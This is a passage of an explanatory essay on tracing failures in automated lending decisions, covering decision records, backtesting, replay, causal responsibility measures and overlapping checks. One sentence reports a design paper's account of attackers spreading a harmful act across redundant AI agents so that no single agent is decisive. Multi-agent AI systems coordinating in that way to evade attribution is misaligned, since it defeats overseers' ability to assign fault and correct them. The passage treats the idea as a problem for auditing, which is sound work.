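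Brandes also wants the decider to make the record when issuing the decision, because a reader cannot tell an explanation written weeks later from an excuse. One of the automatic checks flags records created more than 24 hours after the decision. A truthful, specific record of a wrong decision is valuable because it lets someone else find the error. Published explanations can fall well short of this. Of 25 statements Brandes examined in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model classified the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the count is rough.

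In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, an overview that builds on the record format, Solozobov (2026) argues that many logging systems store enough to rerun a decision but too little to judge whether the model suited its purpose or whether the right data was available. The lender therefore needs to keep the written policy, the model's test reports and the approval of each cut-off alongside the case records.

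### Rules on single cases, models on groups

A rule applies to every case, so one counterexample proves that the software applies it incorrectly, even if thousands of other results are correct. If a policy requires an income of at least $30,000, testers can try incomes of $29,999, $30,000 and $30,001, as well as a blank field and an income stated per month. If a programmer wrote "more than $30,000" instead of "at least $30,000", the test at exactly $30,000 will reveal the error.

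A single default shows nothing about whether a model's estimate of 3% was right, but with enough loans the lender can test the estimates as a group. Take a batch of 5,000 approved loans with an average predicted default rate of 3%. If the estimates are right and the borrowers default independently of one another, the expected number of defaults is

5,000 × 0.03 = 150

and the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is

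√(5,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 12

About 95% of such batches should have between 126 and 174 defaults. A batch with 240 defaults has 90 more than expected, or about 7.5 standard deviations. Chance would almost never produce such an excess under these assumptions, so the model or its inputs are suspect.

The independence assumption matters a great deal, however. Borrowers tend to lose their jobs at the same time in a recession, and one bad year can follow another. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, proposes a correction to the standard test that accounts for both kinds of dependence.

 

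The correction that *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* calls for can be large even when defaults are only weakly dependent. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the standard deviation of the number of defaults grows by a factor of √(1 + 4,999ρ). With ρ = 0.001, it rises from 12 to about 30, and 240 defaults are still three standard deviations above the expected number. With ρ = 0.005, it is about 62, and 240 defaults are unremarkable. The lender should therefore check whether other lenders' defaults also rose before blaming the model.

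Replaying the decisions with corrected data can help show whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs. The 240 defaults are 4.8% of the 5,000 loans. Suppose many files were missing some of the applicants' debts. The lender adds the debts as they stood at the time and scores all the loans again. If the average estimated default risk rises to about 4.8%, the missing data explains the excess defaults. If it stays near 3%, the model or the economy is still the more likely explanation.

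It also helps to check which borrowers account for the extra defaults. If most are self-employed and the model was built for salaried staff, the fault may be the decision to use it more widely. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

One case can still expose a fault in how the software runs a model. If the approved version produces 4% from the stored inputs but the record has 9%, something went wrong in the calculation, whatever the borrower later did. A lender that bought its model may be unable to make this check alone because, according to the Federal Reserve guidance, vendors do not always hand over the code, data or method.

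A single case can prove that the software used a cut-off of 8% when the policy was 10%, but whether 10% was a sensible choice depends partly on the results of many loans.

### Using people to simulate a repair

Replay needs a correct version of the faulty part. If an income was mistyped, the payslip has the correct figure, but if the model is at fault, a better one may not exist yet. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) had people correct a component's output by hand instead. Their method was designed for chains of machine-learning components, where every part can be partly right, whereas earlier engineering methods diagnosed systems whose parts either work or fail.

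The researchers studied a system that wrote captions for photographs in three steps. A visual detector chose words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe what it found in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned those words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose the best.

Paid online workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs. In other tasks, workers corrected one component's output, for example by removing an object that was not in the picture, deleting captions that made no sense, or picking the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining steps and had workers rate the new captions.

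| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, but the experiment showed the opposite. Even a perfect reranker could not have chosen a good caption for every photograph, because for 19.2% of them most workers found no good caption among the ten available.

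Some corrections made the result worse. For example, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely. Across all the photographs, correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A drop that small could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues also suggest that correcting a component can make results worse if engineers have tuned a later one to compensate for its mistakes.

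The same could happen at the fictional lender. Suppose its reviewers have learned that the model overstates the risk of seasonal workers, so they approve nearly all of those in the grey band. The modellers then correct the estimates. If the reviewers keep approving nearly all seasonal workers in the band, they will approve some who really are risky, and losses will rise even though the repair was correct. The lender should therefore test a repair on the whole process before adopting it.

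In other captions, more than one component was at fault. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had given the word a low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Testing repairs separately and together can show how much each one helps, although the number of combinations grows with the number of components.

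The method was fairly cheap, at no more than $1,850 for the full set of corrections on 1,000 photographs, but it requires outputs that people can understand and correct. A person can see that a photograph contains no blender, but can't tell by looking at an applicant that her true chance of default is 3%. A lender could have people simulate better document checks or cleaner data, but it would still need repayment results to test a better risk estimate.

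### Faults between components

The hand-off between two components can fail even when each component meets its own standard. Solozobov describes a payment system that sends transactions to review at a risk score of 0.75. One transaction scores 0.72, passes without review and later proves to be fraudulent. The rule worked, and a score of 0.72 did not guarantee that the payment was genuine. An investigator has to check whether the model scored the payment correctly, whether 0.75 was suitable for that type of transaction, and whether the record contains enough to judge the score and threshold together. The record therefore needs the score, the threshold, the rules that ran and the reasons for the threshold.

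Suppose the modellers released a new version of the model the week before, and it gives slightly lower scores, so payments that used to score 0.78 now score 0.72. The new version ranks payments as well as the old one, and the rule still uses the approved threshold of 0.75. The payment goes to review when it is replayed with the old model, and also when it is replayed with the new model and a threshold lowered to 0.69 to match. The fault was that nobody adjusted the threshold when the model changed.

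Such faults are easy to overlook because data scientists usually maintain the model while business or compliance staff maintain the rules, and, as Solozobov observes, neither group may fully understand how the two interact. Besides a named owner for each component, someone therefore has to be responsible for checking the hand-off whenever the model or the rules change.

Late data can cause a similar failure. In another of Solozobov's examples, a transaction scores 0.62 instead of 0.85 because its data is out of date. The data is in the right format, so automatic checks accept it. Replaying the decision with the stored data gives 0.62 every time, so the decision looks sound. An investigator can find the fault only by comparing the stored data with the data in the source system.

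What the software does when a component fails to respond also matters. If the scoring service is down and the next program treats a missing score as zero, every payment passes. Solozobov's record format has a field that shows whether the system was set to let cases through or block them during such a failure. Both of Solozobov's papers are analytical, and neither measures how often hand-offs fail in working systems.

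### Checking the reviewer

The investigator checks the reviewer last because the reviewer's judgement depends on what the earlier stages showed her. A reviewer can't be rerun like software. She may remember the case, and if she knows that the borrower defaulted, the outcome may affect how she judges it, as it did for Baron and Hershey's participants.

An investigator cannot exactly rerun a human reviewer's decision, but can give the original file to several other reviewers without telling them the decision or the outcome. If nearly all of them decide differently, the first reviewer probably made a mistake. If they split evenly, the policy may be too vague to settle the case. The investigator can also test whether a missing letter would have mattered by giving one group the original file and another group the same file with the letter restored. These tests show how reviewers tend to decide,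 which is weaker evidence than an exact rerun of a rule. Brandes therefore wants a record to identify any part of a decision that nobody can repeat, so that later readers do not mistake a judgement for a calculation.

### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

Wrongful refusals are harder to find than wrongful approvals. A default prompts the lender to reopen the file, but unless a refused applicant complains, nothing draws attention to the refusal. The lender also can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. According to *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit data, a frequent response is to leave out refused applicants and measure a score's performance only on approved ones. A model could then greatly overstate one group's risk, cause the lender to refuse nearly everyone in it, and still appear accurate.

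The lender can find some wrongful refusals without knowing who would have repaid. It can sample refused files, compare the incomes with payslips, rerun the rules and confirm the cut-offs. This would catch the applicant with $28,000 on file, but not someone whom the model wrongly rated as risky from correct data.

*How Costly is Noise?* estimates the risk of applicants the lender had refused from how they repaid other loans. This was possible because more than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their credit report. The evidence is indirect, since a person might keep up with a car loan and still default on a personal one.

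Lending to people regardless of their scores gives more direct evidence. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from Kreditech, a German lender that had granted 1,967 small loans without scoring. The default rate in that sample was 1.7 times the rate among applicants accepted in the usual way. The sample included people a scorecard would normally have refused, so the higher rate is consistent with the scorecard screening out riskier applicants on the whole. The lender had to accept extra defaults to get this information.

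The fictional lender could run a smaller test by lending to a random 100 of the 2,000 people it refuses at the cut-off each month. Suppose their predicted default rate averages 15%. The lender should then expect 15 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 if the borrowers default independently. If only five default, the model probably overstates the risk of these applicants, and some of the monthly refusals are mistakes. If 15 default, the test gives no reason to doubt the estimates, even though the other 85 borrowers repaid their loans.

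## Why overlapping roles defeat attribution, and when they do not

The checks and replays described so far work best when each component answers its own question. Many organisations don't divide the work that cleanly. A lender may set a minimum income because people on low incomes default more often, use a model that also predicts default, and employ reviewers who refuse anyone they expect to default. Overlap of this kind, where two or more components answer the same question about the same case, can make a bad decision impossible to trace. The argument has three premises:

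1. To attribute a bad decision to a component, an investigator has to find a difference that this component made.
2. When roles overlap, more than one component can produce the same decision in the same case.
3. The organisation stored only the final decision.

If all three hold, cases with different causes leave identical records, and nobody can recover from those records which component made the difference.

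An organisation can remove the third premise by storing more data, without redesigning anything. A lender that kept its inputs and software versions can also rerun the rules and the model to recover their results. It can't recover a reviewer's verdict this way, so a verdict that nobody wrote down is usually lost.

### Two sufficient causes

Suppose a lender's policy sets the minimum income at $25,000, but someone has entered $30,000 in the software. The lender runs the rule and the model on every application and refuses if either result is a refusal. An applicant earns $28,000, so the rule wrongly refuses her. The model refuses her too, because a programming error raises her estimated default risk from 6% to 14%, and the cut-off is 10%. An investigator replays the case with different repairs:

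| Repair | Rule | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimum income corrected | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model corrected | Refuse | Pass | Refuse |
| Both corrected | Pass | Pass | Approve |

Correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so the "but for" test clears both of them, although together they cost her the loan. (If 14% had been her true risk, policy would have required a refusal anyway, and the wrong minimum would have affected only the reason the lender gave her.)

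Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of cause that handles such cases. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For this lender, let R = 1 if the rule refuses, M = 1 if the model refuses and D = 1 if the lender refuses. Then

D = max(R, M)

In simplified form, an event is an actual cause of a result if it meets these conditions:

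- The event and the result both happened.
- There is some contingency, meaning an imagined change to other variables, under which the result depends on the event. The contingency must not prevent the result while the event is still in place.
- The event includes nothing superfluous.

If the model had passed the applicant (M = 0), the decision would depend entirely on the rule, and the rule's refusal would still be enough to produce it. The rule's refusal is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the model's. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match alone would burn it down.

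The NESS test in law is similar. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The wrong minimum was sufficient by itself, so it counts as a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the definition above.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the definition into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

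1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning vote has a degree of 1. For the applicant who earns $28,000, one other thing would have to change (the model's refusal) before the rule mattered, so the rule's degree is one half. The model's is also one half. If a reviewer had refused her independently as well, each of the three would have a degree of one third.

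These degrees can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of a whole. In the earlier case, the refusal needed both a cut-off wrongly set at 8% and an estimate wrongly raised to 9%. Correcting either fault would have prevented it, so each has a degree of 1 and the two add up to 2. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit groups of AI agents, makes the same point. The degrees are most useful for planning repairs, because a fault with a degree of 1 was worth repairing alone, while one with a degree of one half needed another repair alongside it.

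The order in which the components run also matters. At the fictional lender, a knock-out rule ends the case before the model starts. Chockler and Halpern give a parallel example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 0, even though it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's has a degree of 1, or 1/2 if one excludes the odd contingency in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Likewise, a model that never ran did not cause the refusal. Yet if the lender repairs only the rule, the next such applicant will reach the faulty model and be refused too. After a repair, the lender should therefore rerun the case through the whole process, including the stages it never reached the first time.

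An investigator's answer can even depend on which fields the lender chose to store. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightens the definition so that an investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Neither fault is then a cause of the refusal alone. The pair is the cause, and each fault is part of it. Halpern then shows what happens when the description includes how the result came about. Applied to the lender:

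| What the record distinguishes | Finding under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|
| Only whether the lender refused | The two refusals are jointly the cause |
| Refused by the rule only, by the model only, or by both | Each refusal is a cause |
| Refused by the rule, or by the model only | The rule is the cause, and the model is not even part of it |

The last row describes software that checks the rule before the model and records only the first reason it finds to refuse. The model's fault would be missing from the record of every case in which the rule also refused. Halpern and Pearl accept that the answer depends on the variables one chooses and regard this as an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which description is better. At a lender, the programmer who designed the log has usually made that choice long before anyone argues about it.

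*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures among AI agents, describes how an attacker could exploit overdetermination by spreading a harmful act across redundant agents, so that removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. It proposes a separate score for the group, which is close to 1 when the agents were decisive together but not individually.

If a lender stored only "refused", an investigator could still estimate the average responsibility of the rule and the model for wrongful refusals. Suppose past audits found that 50% of wrongful refusals came from the rule alone, 30% from the model alone and 20% from both. The rule's expected degree of responsibility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.6, and the model's is 0.4. But every wrongly refused applicant would get the same two figures, so they don't help explain a particular refusal.

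When the record can't settle such a case, people may blame the reviewer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants divided responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did. Teams that mix humans and AIs seem to be different. In the scenarios in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), two team members shared responsibility for a failure, and participants shifted it towards the human when the other member was an AI, although nothing in the scenarios justified this. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a person and an AI in a story about hacking bank accounts, and found that participants attributed more causality to the person than to the AI for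 the same decision. These judgements were about invented stories, so they only suggest how people would assign blame for real failures.

### One error rate, several explanations

Overlap also makes it hard to attribute errors across many cases. Suppose the lender now sends every application to a reviewer, together with the model's advice. Auditors examine 1,000 applicants who should all have been approved under its policy, and find that the lender refused 100 of them. A wrongful refusal can happen because the reviewer accepted wrong advice or because she reversed correct advice. The wrongful refusal rate w is therefore

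w = m·a + (1 − m)·r

where m is how often the model wrongly advises refusal, a is how often reviewers accept that wrong advice, and r is how often they reverse correct advice. Here w is 0.10, which fits very different lenders:

| Lender | m | a | r | Refusals after wrong advice | Refusals after correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, reviewers who always agree | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
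| Faultless model, reviewers who reverse it | 0 | any | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| Faults in both | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60 | 40 |

The lender with the faulty model should repair it and get its reviewers to question the advice, while the lender with the faultless model should get its reviewers to follow the advice. If they swapped remedies, the first lender would still refuse 10% wrongly, because its reviewers already follow all the advice. The second could only do worse, because every additional reversal of a faultless model's advice is a mistake.

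Collecting more cases doesn't solve this. With one equation and three unknowns, a million files would give a more precise figure for w but wouldn't help us choose between these explanations. Statisticians call quantities like m, a and r unidentifiable when no amount of the same kind of data can determine them.

Recording the model's advice separates them. In the last row of the table, auditors would find that reviewers refused 60 of the 200 files with wrong advice and 40 of the 800 with correct advice. That gives m = 0.20, a = 0.30 and r = 0.05. Chance would typically shift the estimate of a by about three percentage points and that of r by less than one.

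The auditors need to know who should have been approved. Nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the method works better for mistakes about eligibility than for mistakes about risk.

### Components that change one another

With all three rates in hand, the lender might try to predict the effect of a repair. Suppose it starts with faults in both components, as in the last row of the table, and halves the model's error rate from 0.20 to 0.10. If reviewers behave as before, wrongful refusals should fall from 10% to

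0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 7.5%

But reviewers who see better advice may start to trust it more. If they now accept 80% of the wrong advice and reverse only 2% of the correct advice, the rate is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%

The model is much better, but the decisions have hardly improved. Blaming the reviewers alone for the remaining errors would be misleading, because the better model changed how they worked. Replaying an old case with the new model would not reveal that change, since the stored review dates from when reviewers were more suspicious of the model.

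In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described a version of this problem, which they called entanglement and summed up as "changing anything changes everything". Their examples were a model in which changing one input shifts the importance of all the others, and chains in which one model learns to correct another's output. Improving the earlier model in such a chain can make the whole system worse, much as correcting the detector's list of activities slightly lowered caption quality in Nushi and colleagues' experiment.

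People adapt to faulty components too. In April 2025, two men allegedly took firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where AI scanners selected visitors for a manual search. Early reports suggested human error in the search. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scanners may have produced so many false alarms that tired staff stopped expecting to find anything. If so, the scanners' earlier false alarms contributed to the failure, even though they correctly flagged the two men.

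### Whether deeper human involvement blurs responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues also make a more general claim. They argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off, in which the more a person can influence an AI system's work, the harder it becomes to attribute a failure. To compare systems, they borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is an abstract computer that can pause and put a question to an outside source, called the oracle. In their account the oracle is a person, and what matters is how the machine uses that person:

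| Type of involvement | What the person can do | Formal counterpart | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Only stop the process | Total function | Take the suggested route or ignore it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one question, which settles the output | Many-one reduction | Choose the fastest or the most fuel-efficient route |
| Involved interaction | Answer several questions, with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction | Discuss the purpose and date of a trip, after which the planner may suggest a train |

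They prefer involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice problems and apply their own values. But they argue that the person's answers change what the machine does next, while the machine's questions change how the person sees the case, so they think it may be impossible to tell how a person's input affected the result, even from a complete log.

The formal part of the paper sorts systems into types. It does not prove the claim about responsibility, which rests on an informal argument without data. In one doubtful step of that argument, Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting what a process will do as equivalent to explaining what it has done. Before a machine asks 20 yes-or-no questions, more than a million sequences of answers are possible (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), but afterwards the log shows which one occurred. An oracle machine is also deterministic between questions,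 so an investigator can rerun each stretch of its work and confirm the result.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. Suppose an investigator suspects that the reviewer's third answer caused a bad decision. The investigator changes that answer and reruns the software, which now asks a fourth question that the reviewer was never asked, so the log has no answer to it. Asking the reviewer now is a poor substitute, because she may know how the case ended. Even a complete log may therefore not show what would have happened if she had answered differently, which the "but for" test requires.

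How serious this is depends more on what the questions are than on how many there are. Software might refer three questions to a reviewer: whether a payslip is genuine, whether an employer's letter explains a gap in earnings, and whether the applicant qualifies for a hardship exception. An investigator can check each answer against documents or written policy, and find a mistake without reconstructing the rest of the exchange. If the software and the reviewer instead pass a draft opinion of the applicant's reliability back and forth, both are answering the same question at every step, and it is hard to tell which contribution was wrong. Both exchanges could count as involved interaction, but the roles overlap only in the second.

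A single human decision at the end does not guarantee clarity either. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a decision as solely automated where a lender relied heavily on the agency's score. Chiodo and colleagues explain that a person appeared to make the final decision but considered only the score.

Chiodo and colleagues are also wary of blaming the person nearest the failure. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. The operator had been looking away from the road, but the car gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. She faced all the criminal liability, although an official investigation had also criticised the company's safety culture. For cases where nobody can identify the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might look to British asbestos litigation. Workers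 had developed a fatal cancer after exposure at several employers, and no one could tell which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of it owed 30% of the damages. A similar rule could compensate a wrongly refused loan applicant, but the lender still wouldn't know which part of its system to repair.

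### The case for layered checks

Engineers often build in overlap on purpose, and with good reason. The psychologist James Reason modelled an organisation's defences as a series of layers, each with weaknesses. Some weaknesses lie dormant for years, and an accident happens when weaknesses in all the layers coincide. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) likewise starts from the premise that incidents develop through several failures in combination. On this view, more than one component should be able to catch the same mistake.

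The benefit can be very large. Suppose a rule, a model and a reviewer each look for fraud, and the lender refuses an application if any of them flags it. Each misses 10% of fraudulent applications, and their mistakes are independent. One check would let through 100 of every 1,000 fraudulent applications, and all three together let through

1,000 × 0.10³ = 1

It would be hard to justify removing two of the checks so that an investigator could more easily explain the frauds that remained.

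Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, again independently, the lender refuses 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so three checks may suit million-dollar transfers but not emergency benefits.

Overlapping checks affect attribution differently for the two kinds of error. A fraudulent application gets through only if all three checks miss it. Any one of them could have stopped it, so each miss passes the "but for" test, and an investigator has three causes to examine. One false alarm is enough to refuse an honest applicant, and two or more make the refusal overdetermined. With these figures, the lender wrongly refuses about 1,426 of every 10,000 honest applicants. In about 1,354 of those cases, only one check raised a false alarm. The other 5% or so are overdetermined,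 so a lender that stores each check's result can trace nearly all these refusals to a single check.

Some tension remains between fault tolerance and attribution. Chockler and Halpern note that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for an outcome. By their measure, when all three checks flag a fraudulent application, each has a degree of one third, which means any two could have failed without letting it through. The degrees are the same when all three wrongly flag an honest applicant, but then an investigator has to correct three mistakes to change the decision.

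Overlapping checks can also hide a broken component. If the model stopped detecting fraud, the other two checks would still catch 99% of it. Missed cases would rise from 1 to 10 in every 1,000 fraudulent applications, which a busy department could easily attribute to chance. Comparing each check's stored results would reveal the failure much sooner, because the model would no longer flag applications that the rule and the reviewer both stopped.

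Woods and colleagues doubt attribution itself, arguing that attributing error to a person, team or organisation is fundamentally a social and psychological process rather than an objective, technical one. An erroneous action should be the start of an investigation, since it is usually a symptom of something else. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, as Chiodo and colleagues recount it, fits this view. The alarm worked, but its message did not specify where the fire was. An employee on his third day in the job sent a guard, who went to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Choosing one of these failures as the cause would be arbitrary.

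However, failure attribution does not require a single cause, and the "but for" test can identify several. The criticism is strongest when an investigator must decide what a person should have done, or how far back to look. It is much weaker against a finding that the software used $30,000 when the policy was $25,000, because people can check that even if they disagree about who deserves the blame.

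### When stored verdicts are enough

Failures can still be attributed when roles overlap if each component assesses the case independently and the lender stores each verdict. Both conditions take some effort to meet. When a knock-out rule ends the case, the later stages produce no verdict, so the lender would have to run the model on refused applicants as well, or at least on a sample of them. That may mean paying for credit reports it would not otherwise need.

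The components' errors are often not independent, because the components share data. Suppose 2% of honest applicants have a false debt on the credit report that all three fraud checks use, and all three flag them for it. Even if each check still wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants overall, the overdetermined share of wrongful refusals rises from about 5% with independent checks to about 21%, which makes mistakes harder to trace. Shared weaknesses also reduce protection. If half of the fraud that each check misses involves one type of forged document that fools all three, about 50 in every 1,000 fraudulent applications get through, compared with 1 if the checks were independent.

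An investigator can still trace a failure to shared data if the error lies in one figure. Correcting the false debt changes all three results at once, so the debt passes the "but for" test even though no single check does. This is another reason to check the inputs first. Shared training is harder to trace because a model that learned from the reviewers' past decisions may share their mistakes, and there is no single figure to correct.

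Independence also fails when the reviewer sees the model's advice before forming her own view. The equation for wrongful refusals helps to show how much this matters, because it can be rewritten as

w = r + m·(a − r)

If the advice had no influence and all files were equally difficult, reviewers would refuse the same share of applicants whatever the model advised, so a would equal r and the model's mistakes would have no effect. In the earlier example a was 0.30 and r was 0.05, so reviewers were six times as likely to refuse an applicant wrongly when the model had advised refusal. This doesn't prove that the advice misled them, because the files that confuse a model may also confuse people.

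To tell the difference, the lender can hide the advice from reviewers in a random selection of cases. Suppose the results, scaled to 1,000 applicants who should be approved, are as follows:

| Model's advice | Applicants | Wrongly refused, advice shown | Wrongly refused, advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Correct | 800 | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 104 |

Wrong advice led to about 20 additional refusals, while correct advice prevented about 24. The remaining 40 refusals in the first row would probably have happened anyway. Because these figures are differences between groups, the lender can't tell from them which 20 people the advice harmed, but it can rely on them to decide what to repair.

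*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a similar comparison to measure blame. It calculates how much more likely a wrong decision is when people work with a model than when they decide alone, and reduces the result if the model saves money. At this lender, people working with the model make 100 wrongful refusals, against 104 when they decide alone, so the blame for introducing the model is zero. That is a reasonable judgement of the policy, but some of the refused applicants would have got a loan without the model's advice.

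For individual failures, they propose a different rule. If people deciding alone would also have made the mistake and the software had sent the case to a person, that person is responsible. In all other cases, the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for requesting human help are responsible. This applies even when human help would have changed nothing, because they think the AI should have asked for it. Because the rule uses a standard of conduct, it can assign responsibility where a causal test cannot.

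A more direct way to keep human verdicts independent is to have the reviewer enter her decision before she sees the model's advice, and then let her change it. The lender stores both decisions, so the investigator can see in each file whether the advice changed her mind. This takes longer, so a lender might do it only for a sample or for the most consequential cases. The two decisions also don't show how carefully she thought. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which discusses AI in peer review, observes that a trace of contributions can show where a judgement originated but not whether the reviewer has genuinely taken responsibility for it.

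Even good records may show that several components could have prevented the same bad decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI programs that write software, discusses failures in which several steps could count as decisive because a later check might still have caught the error. It argues that a checker that was never assigned to look for a problem should not become responsible for it merely because it could have noticed it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose only job is to authenticate payslips should not be held responsible for a minimum income that someone else entered wrongly. But a lender can apply this principle only if it decided before the failure which component was responsible for which question.

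## Eligibility rules that end up inside a model

A lender can use a rule to decide a question and still end up with a model that decides it too. This happens easily with eligibility conditions, which a law, contract or policy sets. An eligibility rule in software has a version, an owner, a reason that staff can state and a line of code that they can change. When the rule becomes part of a model, it still affects decisions but loses some or all of these attributes.

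### How a rule gets into a model

A model can pick up a rule from past decisions. If the fictional lender refused everyone with an income below $30,000 and then trains a model on its old files, marked "approved" or "refused", the model learns to treat such incomes as a strong sign of refusal. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, such training may not recover the weight that people gave to each criterion, so the income rule can shape the model's results even though staff can't look it up anywhere.

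The lender then loses track of which version of the rule is in use. If the minimum was $28,000 in the older files and $30,000 in the newer ones, the model blends the two. The lender also can no longer change the rule quickly, because the model needs examples of decisions under the new policy, and none exist on the day the policy starts.

Training on repayment avoids copying the refusals, but it provides no data on the people who were refused. If a lender has never lent to anyone earning less than $30,000, its model has to predict how they would repay by extrapolating from people who earn more.

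An eligibility rule can also end up inside a model when the model uses the variable that the rule tests. This is often sensible, since income helps to predict default, and an applicant can meet the minimum income and still be a poor risk. But it makes it less clear who is responsible for the minimum. If the credit policy accepts an income of $26,000 and the model penalises that income heavily, the modelling team has in effect set a higher minimum. The reason on a refusal notice also becomes ambiguous, because "income" could mean that the applicant missed a fixed minimum or that her income raised her predicted risk. Removing income from the model may not help much, because rent, occupation and employer can stand in for it.

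A lender may also delete the rule and rely on the model's cut-off. Take an invented model in which p is the chance of default, y is income in thousands of dollars and d is the share of income that goes on debt payments:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.6 − 0.08y + 3d

With a cut-off of 10%, the left side must be below −2.2, so the lender approves applicants only if

y > 20 + 37.5d

Someone who spends 10% of her income on debts now needs about $23,700, and someone who spends 40% needs about $35,000. This may be a better policy than one minimum for everybody. But if the modellers retrain the model after a bad year and the first number changes from −0.6 to −0.4, both minimums rise by $2,500, although nobody decided to raise them and the approved cut-off is still 10%.

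Finally, an organisation can treat a prediction as if it were an eligibility criterion. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people who are unable to work. Its model predicts that people with a certain injury return to work after 60 days on average, and the agency stops paying on day 60. It is then basing its decision on when such people usually go back, instead of whether the claimant can work. The predicted average may be accurate, but a claimant who still can't work on day 61 has lost her benefit, and the agency can't name a condition she no longer meets.

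### A lower minimum income that helps few people

Suppose the fictional lender uses the model it trained on past approvals and refusals, including refusals under the income rule. It then lowers the minimum income from $30,000 to $25,000. Of the 2,000 applicants a month whom the rule used to refuse, 600 now pass and receive a score. The model refuses 540 of them.

| Applicants a month | Minimum of $30,000 | Minimum of $25,000 |
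|---|---|---|
| Refused by the income rule | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Passed on to the model | 8,000 | 8,600 |
| Approved with an income below $30,000 | 0 | 60 |
| Refused in the whole process | 4,400 | 4,340 |

The rule log shows that the change took effect. A manager who reads only that log will see 600 fewer refusals and may conclude that the new policy is working, but only 60 more people a month get a loan.

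Investigating a single refusal may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who earns $27,000. Her income is correct on file, the software applied the new minimum, the lender ran the approved version of the model, and the cut-off is the one the policy owner chose. The model also matches past decisions, which was the standard its builders set. The builders made the mistake months before she applied, when they chose the training data.

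The old rule had hidden this mistake because it refused every case below $30,000 before the model ran. If the lender had run both on every application, the rule and the model would each have refused many of those cases on its own.

Some of the 540 may really be too risky to lend to. The lender needs to test the model to find out how many it refuses because of the old rule.

### Tests for an absorbed rule

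The quickest test is to change only the eligibility variable and watch the score. The lender takes a real file, enters a series of incomes and leaves everything else alone. In this invented example, the score runs from 0 to 1 and the model refuses at 0.5 or more:

| Income entered | Score |
|---|---|
| $26,000 | 0.83 |
| $28,000 | 0.81 |
| $29,900 | 0.80 |
| $30,000 | 0.36 |
| $32,000 | 0.34 |

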